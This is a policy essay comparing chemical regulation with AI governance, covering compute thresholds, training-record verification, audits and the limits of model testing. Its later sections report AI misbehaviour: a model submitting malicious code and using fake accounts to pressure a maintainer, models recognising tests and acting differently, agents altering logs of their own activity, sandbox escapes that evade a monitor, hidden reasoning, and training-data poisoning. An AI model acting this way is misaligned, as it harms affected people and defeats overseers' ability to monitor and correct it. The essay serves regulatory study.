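In October 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH that would have improved the registration files, simplified restrictions and tightened controls on imports. It postponed the proposal several times. Its internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission had dropped the plan. The Commission intends to make smaller changes through a procedure that does not need a full vote of the Parliament and member states, and to enforce the existing rules more strictly against imports.

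Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, had counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry and only 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). The Council's paper gives another reason for the decision: European producers were already struggling with energy costs and with foreign competitors, some of which ignore EU rules. AI developers make the same complaint about strict rules at home, and the import figures suggest the complaint is not only an excuse.

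#### The nearest AI equivalent

China comes closest to applying this principle to AI, with its security assessment and registration for influential public services. In the EU, a developer can start selling a general-purpose model before any official has read its technical records.

A stricter version would require developers to register a set of test results before releasing a model. Experience with REACH suggests that checking whether the set is complete would not be enough. A developer could report every required result but have run the tests badly, for instance by asking about biological weapons only in English.

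### Phasing out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s the world made about a million tonnes of them a year. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production, and later agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Production fell to almost nothing, making the protocol one of the most successful attempts to remove a harmful product from the world market.

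Several conditions made phasing out CFCs easier. Few companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. Those companies could also make and sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers. Rich countries paid into a fund that covered much of the cost for poorer ones.

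Governments enforce the treaty mainly through annual reports of production, imports and exports, which left room for smuggling. Developing countries could still produce CFCs legally after 1996, while American and European motorists still needed them for car air conditioners. The rules also allowed trade in recycled CFCs, so smugglers could label new ones as recycled. US officials in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second to cocaine in value among goods smuggled through the port. In 1997 governments agreed to require licences for imports and exports.

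#### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The researchers detected the rise without visiting any factories, by measuring the gas in the air at remote sites and finding that its concentration was falling much more slowly than it should have been.

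The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and the origin of the rest is still uncertain. Environmental investigators had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China increased its inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier level.

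The treaty's reporting system had missed the violation for years, but scientists could independently check every producer at once by measuring the air. AI regulators have no equivalent, because running a forbidden model on private computers does not release a trace that researchers in another country can measure.

#### Few producers and uncertain substitutes

The companies that can train the most capable models are about as few as the old CFC producers, so their governments could conceivably agree to a phase-out. Trade measures could also work, because developers depend on specialised chips from a few suppliers, and a country outside the agreement could lose access to those chips.

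The comparison is weaker for production after a ban. The Chinese foam makers needed a steady supply of CFC-11, so somebody had to buy raw materials and run a chemical plant, and inspectors could stop the supply by closing the plant. A model needs the equivalent of a plant only once, for training. A phase-out could prevent new dangerous models, but closing the laboratory that trained an open-weight model would not reduce the number of copies.

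Whether a substitute exists depends on what a government wants to phase out. For most customers, a model that knows little virology is an acceptable replacement for one that knows a lot. CFC regulators exempted some essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and an AI regulator could similarly let approved laboratories use the virology module that Roland and colleagues designed. But if the government wanted to stop developers from building more capable models altogether, developers would have no equally profitable substitute, and so would lack the commercial reason DuPont had for accepting the treaty.

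### When the replacement is also harmful

Bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics and in the coating on many till receipts, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. When customers and regulators turned against it, some manufacturers switched to a closely related molecule, bisphenol S (BPS), and could truthfully label their products "BPA-free".

In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPA's substitutes. On average, BPS had about 0.32 times the oestrogen-like strength of BPA, although the results varied widely. If manufacturers use as much BPS as they did BPA, the hormonal effect falls by about two-thirds. The switch may therefore have helped, but much less than buyers would expect from the label. In 2012 Chunyang Liao and colleagues had already found BPS in 81 per cent of urine samples from the United States and seven Asian countries. The EU limited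 BPA in receipts from January 2020 and listed BPS as a substance of very high concern in 2023.

#### Thousands of related chemicals

The same thing has happened on a larger scale with per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS). Manufacturers use these chemicals in raincoats, non-stick pans, firefighting foam and many other products because they repel water and grease and withstand heat. According to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, all PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, so the chemicals do not break down easily.

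PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS, was among the existing chemicals that TSCA left unreviewed. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty after EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA's risks for more than 20 years. DuPont later replaced PFOA in its manufacturing with GenX, another PFAS.

When the EU bans one PFAS, manufacturers often replace it with another, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). About 10,000 PFAS are known, companies make and use over 1,400 of them, and a single restriction takes five years on average. The EU had adopted only 11 restrictions on hazardous substances of all kinds since 2022, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The auditors also concluded that the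 "no data, no market" principle had remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because companies had not supplied enough information to assess most of them. A third of member states made no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

Five European countries therefore proposed to restrict all PFAS as a group, with exceptions for particular uses. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. ECHA's last committee opinion came on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). The committee backed the restriction, and EU legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Five and a half years is slow, but evaluating the same chemicals one at a time would take far longer.

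The United States is still trying to find out which PFAS are being manufactured. EPA has repeatedly delayed a rule that requires manufacturers to report on them. In August 2026, the Senate rejected a bill to overturn the latest delay (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

#### Slight variants of a restricted model

A ban that identified an AI model by its exact file would be useless, because anyone with the weights could change one number out of a trillion and produce a different file with the same abilities. Replacing a banned chemical takes more work, because a chemist has to find a new molecule that does the same job.

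The EU has already decided when an altered model counts as new. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This protects small firms that adapt a model for their customers. But removing a model's refusals, as a tester did with Kimi K2.5, takes far less than a third of the original computing power, so the changes that matter most for safety can fall below the threshold.

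Restricting a whole group, as the EU plans to do with PFAS, is a better approach, but the group needs a definition that officials can apply. A laboratory can check whether a molecule contains the carbon-fluorine structure. A law on AI models could cover every model derived from a named original, or every model with a particular ability. A developer could evade the first definition by distilling the original into a new model and denying the connection. Officials could apply the second only if they had a reliable test of the ability.

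Substitution can also happen in the training data. If a law banned training on a list of virology papers, a developer could train on another model's summaries of them. A rule that restricted the whole subject would be harder to evade, just as a restriction on all PFAS is harder to evade than a ban on PFOA.

### Does a released model persist like PFAS?

PFAS can build up in the body and remain in soil and water for decades, so people would go on drinking them even if every factory stopped making them. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) reports that studies link some of them to cancer and infertility, and that estimates put the health costs in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year.

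A published model lasts at least as long as PFAS, since a file does not decay and its owners can keep copying it. But a model does harm only if somebody runs it, which takes suitable chips and electricity, and somebody acts on what it produces. PFAS in a river reach people who never chose to use them, and once a chemical is in the groundwater, there is nobody left to stop. Police can still arrest a person who misuses a model.

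The danger from an old model can also shrink. A model that can exploit a flaw in a web browser becomes less useful to an attacker once most people have updated the browser. This is much less true of biology, where the equivalent of an update is a vaccine, which takes months or years to develop and distribute. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more people run the same model. The case for treating release as irreversible is therefore strong for models that could help with biological weapons and weaker for those that are only good at finding software flaws.

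### A molecule stays the same and a model does not

Every molecule of TCE is identical, whoever made it. A laboratory in Japan can repeat a toxicity test from Germany and expect a similar result, and regulators in many countries accept each other's data for this reason. Scientists still argue about what the results mean for people, as the methylene chloride case shows, but they are arguing about the same substance.

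Like a chemical's composition, a model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, but the weights alone do not determine what the model can do. A model may fail a task when a tester asks plainly but succeed with a better prompt, a search engine or more time to reason. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such additions improved results on particular tests as much as increasing training computation at least fivefold would have. Most cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training did. A regulator who tested a model in January could therefore find it considerably more capable in June, even if its weights had not changed.

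A chemical's effects also depend to some extent on its surroundings. The dose matters, and two harmless products can form a poisonous gas when mixed. Regulators therefore test chemicals at several doses and warn about known combinations. But nobody can list in advance all the tools a model might be combined with, because other people will invent new ones after the test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an answer is harmful depends mostly on context that the model lacks. For example, the same persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud. They therefore consider safety tests of the model alone largely pointless and argue that defences belong elsewhere, such as in email systems that detect fraud.

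The argument works well for emails but much less well for weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, and there is no equivalent of a spam filter for a new disease. A product rule that required testing for a few abilities with narrow legitimate uses would avoid most of the objection, though it would still have to allow for better tools later.

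### A version of REACH for AI

*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post from 2020, applies the European model directly to AI. For certain uses, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, companies would have to register their systems with a standard set of documents, test them by agreed methods and show that the systems are safe. They would also share data and the cost of testing, as chemical companies do when they register the same substance. After some years, other companies might gain the right to reuse the trained models.

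The post presents this as a thought experiment and includes several objections. Sharing data could encourage companies to collect more than they should, and governments may prefer to ban some uses of AI outright. The approach also suits systems with similar data needs, and there may be few of these.

That last objection has become stronger since 2020. Two factories that make the same solvent can rely on one set of toxicity tests, but two developers never produce the same model, so test results for one are weak evidence about the other. The idea may fit best where companies host identical copies of an open-weight model and could share results. The proposal to open up trained models after a few years fits worst, because a dangerous model that one company controls would become one that nobody can withdraw.

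Agreed testing methods would still be useful for general-purpose models, even if each developer had to run the tests separately. Under proposals for drug-style approval, an official would also decide whether the results are good enough before a model goes on sale. A registration system without that approval step can still help outsiders compare models, which they can't do from the prose that California and the EU now require.

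REACH also partly addresses the problem of changing abilities, because a company has to update its registration when it learns of new risks or new uses. A similar rule could require a developer to report new test results when it gives a registered model web access, longer reasoning time or control of laboratory equipment. This is practical for a model that people use through the developer's own service, since the developer decides which tools to connect. But the people who add tools to an open-weight model may have no connection to the developer and no registration to update, so before publishing the weights, the developer would have to test the model with the tools they are likely to add.

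## Can a regulator check how a model was trained?

A regulator can estimate how much computing power a large training run used. Officials still depend mostly on the developer's own records to find out what the developer did with that computing power. Researchers have designed records that are hard to fake, but have tested them only on models much smaller than the leading ones. Testing the finished model is easier, and it can partly replace inspecting the training when the concern is dangerous abilities. Tests are much less reliable for tendencies such as deception, because leading models often detect that they are being tested.

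### What an inspector can see

An inspector at a chemical plant can use several independent kinds of evidence. Monitors in the chimneys of large US power stations measure sulphur dioxide continuously. The inspector can visit a plant to see whether it has the equipment listed in its permit. Officials can also compare the amount of solvent on suppliers' invoices with the firm's account of where it went, as in Massachusetts. Engineers call this a mass balance. All these methods can still miss a lot, as Amoco's overlooked stacks at Yorktown showed.

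A training run leaves comparable evidence, with different gaps.

| At a chemical plant | For a training run | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chimney monitor | Data centre's power meter | Shows that the chips are busy, but not with what |
| Purchase records | Chip purchases and cloud bills | Show capacity, but not what the model learned |
| Mass balance | Account of all the chips' working hours | Too coarse to reveal small runs |
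| Permit and equipment list | Training code, settings and logs | The developer writes them |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews with staff | Few people may know about a particular decision |
| Samples of waste water | Tests of the finished model | The model may behave differently in a test |

Training data is the hardest part to check. A factory has to keep buying solvent, which leaves invoices, but a developer can download a document without an invoice and delete it after training. Sampling the data helps only if the problem is common. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make models of various sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens might contain 15 billion documents. If an inspector drew 4,000 of them at random, which is the sample size in China's standard, the chance of finding at least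 one of the 250 would be about one in 15,000.

### Counting operations

Computing power is easier to count than data, which is why several laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. For a typical language model, the number of operations in training is roughly:

6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used.

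Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them in use, on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

A training run of this size is hard to hide. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, the run would take 25 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, it would last about 104 days and draw more than 10 megawatts, including cooling. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, whose training run was almost exactly this size.

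*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators like to use computing power: large training runs need physical sites that officials can detect, governments can restrict access to the best chips, and the operations can be counted. But Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States had all relied on developers' figures, with no independent way to verify them. Outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters from its file, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

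#### Why the same number means less over time

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, training the example model would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after that, which is below the EU's threshold. At the fast end, the total would drop below the threshold within a year. With a range this wide, a legislature can't sensibly set a schedule in advance for lowering the threshold.

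Meanwhile, the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. The threshold should rise as developers build bigger models if the law is meant to cover the most capable models of the day, but fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger.

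The formula leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Suppose the example model writes 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from, so this stage adds 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, increasing the total by 18 per cent. Ten times as many attempts would bring the total to 10²⁶, California's threshold. California's law counts reinforcement learning, but officials would need a record of the attempts to confirm the total.

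A model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold rules counts this computation. It lists other ways to get a leading model's abilities while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or enlarging a model after its first training. Distillation has the same effect.

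Developers may eventually be able to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The example model is 40 times that size, so this is not yet practical for a leading model.

*The Closing Window* warns that compute thresholds would stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. For now, officials can use them to identify which companies to question.

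### Reports from cloud companies and data centres

Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari thinks regulators could use these records today. A regulator could check them to see whether a customer had used anything like 25 million chip-hours. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, required cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models.

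Software can also predict from these records whether a customer is training a model. In one test it was right 95 per cent of the time, across ten model designs. But if training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong equally often about both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 95 runs but also flag 495 other jobs. Officials could rule out most of the false alarms by looking only at the biggest jobs. A more serious weakness is that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

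Cloud records also don't cover companies that train on their own chips. Officials could check electricity use, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power readings can't show whether a data centre is training an AI model, running climate models or answering customers' questions. Ansari found no published study of how often these readings would produce false alarms.

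### Meters on the chips

A meter inside each chip would work wherever the chip was. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to change the readings. A secure version would need tamper-resistant hardware, and Ansari found no working prototype of it. Estimates in the review suggest that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

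If chipmakers had started in early 2026, secure meters would therefore have become common between about 2031 and 2034. *The Closing Window*'s estimates suggest that algorithms will have improved enormously by then, so operation counts might no longer be a useful guide to danger when the meters arrive.

Even a perfect meter would measure only the amount of computation, so a developer that filtered virology out of its training data could report the same number of operations as one that did not.

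### Training records that someone can re-run

To check what a model learned from, a regulator needs a record of the training itself as well as the finished model file. A developer can publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a hash does not show how the developer produced the file. Outsiders also can't simply repeat the training and compare results, because training is expensive and involves randomness.

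*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign claims about how they trained a model and tie them to the exact file they release. The claims would cover the datasets, code, settings, chip type, start and end times, and logs. A signature shows who made the claims and makes any later change detectable. A developer can still sign a false claim, but the signed claim would give prosecutors clear evidence if the truth came out.

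Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal addresses false claims, and much of the later work builds on it. As Ansari describes it, the process has four steps:

1. During training, software on the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The developer later hands over a record of the training, and inspectors compare it with the hashes from a sample of chips.
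4. The two sides re-run parts of the training on computers they both trust, to see whether the recorded data and code really turn one snapshot into the next.

If the developer secretly used other data between two snapshots, the re-run should produce different weights. The idea of re-running parts of the training comes from Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method that *SciCheck* (2026) adapts for scientists who want to check each other's models.

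The most practical version so far seems to be the one in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). The system takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and re-runs a random 1 per cent of the steps while training continues. It lengthened training by at most 19 per cent in the main tests. It was almost certain to raise an alarm when false data was spread through a run on the scale that earlier research had found harmful.

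That result depends on how many training steps the developer falsifies. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, a developer who falsified 500 steps would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who falsified only ten would escape about 90 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma spread their false data evenly. A developer who concentrated it in a few steps might be more likely to escape detection, but might also change the model less.

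There are other reasons for caution. Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2 billion parameters and trained on two chips, while the example model is 200 times larger and would need thousands. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for a scientific leaderboard, which they built it for, but it is a weak basis for enforcing a law against a company with billions of dollars at stake. If the overhead stayed at 19 per cent, the example run would take up to 4.8 million extra chip-hours, which would cost nearly $10 million at $2 an hour.

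A verifier can use such a record to check whether a particular document was in the training data. This would help enforce a ban on listed documents, but would help less with a ban on a subject, because a paraphrase of a banned paper would not match the original.

#### Proof without disclosure

Developers don't want to show their methods to inspectors, especially foreign ones. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle solve this, because it proves mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a claim about training is much harder than proving one about a single answer, since training is long, partly random and far more complex.

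Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update of the example model would take about 11 hours to prove on the same equipment, and a million updates would take more than 1,200 years. Pierre Peigné and colleagues argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of leading models is possible, but *OVIG*, also from June 2026, describes current proof systems as costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

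#### Accounting for every chip

A perfect record of one training run doesn't rule out a second, undisclosed run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could verify all the work its data centres did and show that it adds up to their total capacity. This is close to a mass balance, and any capacity left over would need an explanation.

A developer with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year. The example run would use 14 per cent of them, too much to dismiss as idle time. But removing a model's refusals might take a few hundred chip-hours, about a millionth of the total. That is too little to show up on a balance sheet, just as Yorktown's losses were too small to show up against the crude oil it processed.

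An inspector would also have to know how many chips the developer has and whether the declared work was genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could hide real training data inside inputs that look harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests keeping chips in small groups with slow connections between them, so that the groups could not easily train one large model together. An inspector might then need to check only the connections. This arrangement would suit data centres that serve customers, but not one whose owner has permission to train large models.

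### Auditors and whistleblowers

Until such systems are ready, regulators will depend largely on people. An auditor with access to a developer's offices and computers could read the code of a data filter, run it on a sample, compare the result with the logs and question the staff separately. None of this requires new technology. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. The office needs staff who understand the documents it receives. EPA lacked staff with that kind of expertise when Amoco proposed a plan for its whole refinery.

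Audits differ greatly in how much they rely on the developer's honesty. Ansari describes a proposed four-level scale. The top level, meant to detect active deception, includes inspections at short notice, continuous monitoring, and taking hardware apart to test it. The scale's designers think this level is not yet feasible.

Regulators can make an audit easier by asking for information before training starts. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would estimate beforehand how it expects the model's abilities to grow during training. If tests partway through gave very different results, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask what had changed. But abilities sometimes appear suddenly even when the developer has been honest.

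*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler system. Developers would register a model's size, computation, hardware and data sources, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses that use the most advanced models would have to check that they are registered. This gives those businesses a reason to help with enforcement, but they could check only that an entry exists, not that it is accurate.

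Employees can reveal things that no meter records, such as a team switching off a data filter for the last two weeks of training because it was slowing the work down. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers. The main protections in California's SB 53 cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who prepares training data. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

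A whistleblower's report mainly helps an auditor decide where to look, and the auditor still needs logs to confirm it. Both kinds of evidence could weaken if AI agents do more of the work of training models, because fewer employees would see each decision and agents could alter the logs. OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring. Their written reasoning still showed what they were doing. A regulator that relies on logs should therefore require developers to store them where neither staff nor agents can edit them.

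### Can tests of the finished model replace inspection?

A regulator can test a finished model without understanding how it was trained, much as an inspector can sample the water leaving a factory without understanding the process inside. The developer doesn't have to reveal its training process either. But the test is informative only if the model behaves as it normally does while being tested, just as a water sample is informative only if the factory is running normally.

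#### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car used its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

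The official test could not have revealed this, however often EPA repeated it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only after EPA and California made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Catching the company took both a test that resembled normal use and the power to keep a product off the market.

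An AI developer could cheat as Volkswagen did, by training a model to behave well only on the regulator's tests. But a model may also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so investigators could find the instructions and the people responsible. A model's weights contain no line of code that investigators could find, and the developer may not know that the model behaves differently in tests.

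#### Models that recognise tests

Leading models now often treat situations as possible tests. In one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic looked for cases where this recognition did affect behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal signals. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the signals linked awareness of testing to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's own safety report and rightly objects that Anthropic did not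 say how the choices changed, or by how much. The omission matters because the change could be as minor as slightly more politeness or as serious as hiding a willingness to sabotage the user's work.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When researchers replayed the situation in a simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

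Newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. A regulator with only the test results would also struggle to tell which explanation was right. Similarly, if Volkswagen's next car had passed the laboratory test by a wider margin, that would not have shown it was cleaner on the road.

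*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous to them. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, so failing a test should count for more than passing one.

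#### The institute's December report

Testers can look at a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, which may reveal whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported that this evidence is becoming less reliable (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), after predicting a decline of this kind in May. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

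凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. The more a model can solve this way, the less of its thinking needs to appear in its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

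In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitoring program could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

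Despite these results, the institute still considers monitoring valuable, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A law that accepted clean written reasoning as proof of good training would rest on evidence that gets weaker with each generation of models.

#### Abilities, tendencies and records

Whether a test can replace an inspection depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model, a regulator should care more about what the model can do than about which documents the developer removed. The regulator would need the test anyway, because a model trained on clean data could still gain that knowledge through retraining. Fine-tuning the model during the test also makes it harder for the model to hide an ability by answering badly.

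Tests are a poor way to check a model's tendencies. The closest equivalent to driving a car on a real road would be to examine samples of the model's behavior with real users. This requires the developer's cooperation and privacy safeguards for users, and it can begin only once people are using the model.

Tests also can't replace records when a rule concerns the data itself, as copyright rules do. Statistical methods can sometimes show that a model has seen a particular text, because models briefly fit recent training examples too closely. But Liu and Sharma found that one such method could not reliably detect data the developer had not declared.

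### Which training rules can a regulator check?

The table applies this evidence to some existing and proposed rules. "With cooperation" includes cooperation that the law requires, such as a developer keeping logs and admitting auditors.

| Rule | Best evidence | Can officials check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or data summary | The document | Today, though not whether it is true |
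| Report very large training runs | Cloud records, power use, chip purchases | Today, if the run is well above the threshold and at a known site |
| Respect websites' refusals when collecting data | The websites' own visitor logs | Partly today, unless the crawler disguises itself |
| Release no open-weight model with a certain ability | Outside tests, including fine-tuning | Today, as far as the tests are good |
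| Report the exact amount of computation | Training logs | With cooperation |
| Filter a subject out of the training data | Filter code, data records, staff | With cooperation |
| Do not use AI to develop its successor | Records of how staff and agents use the model | With cooperation |
| Carry out no secret training run anywhere | An account of every advanced chip | Not yet |
| Train no model with a tendency to deceive | Tests that the model may recognise | Not reliably |

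Rules that need cooperation are still worth having against a company that fears prosecution and employs hundreds of people who might report violations. Environmental agencies also rely heavily on figures from the firms they regulate. Such rules are much weaker against a foreign government, which can order its developers to keep silent and can refuse to admit inspectors.

A regulator that wants to audit training later has to make developers keep records now. Nobody can use the finished weights to reconstruct the order in which a model was trained on its data, and auditors can't repeat part of a training run if the developer has deleted its snapshots. The law could require developers to keep signed snapshots and data records now, and auditors could examine them once the methods for checking them are ready for the largest models.

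## Should the law prescribe methods, set results or make developers plan?

Each form of rule suits some dangers from AI better than others. A law that prescribes a training method works only if officials know which method is safer, and research on models' written reasoning suggests they could easily choose the wrong one. A law that sets results needs a test that a model can't pass by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested. Officials need to know less to require a plan, but a company can weaken its own plan when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did with its voluntary commitments in February 2026. Other proposals would regulate how people use AI or the company as a whole, make someone pay for harm, or prepare society to withstand it.

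### Regulating use

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could create a "false sense of security".

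These two objections support opposite changes, since the law should cover less if most uses of a large model are harmless and more if small models can be dangerous. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers partly by computing power, so the veto did not commit California to regulating only use.

Federal policy is closer to that position. The Take It Down Act applies to people who post fake intimate images and to the platforms that host them. The Trump administration has also set out to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

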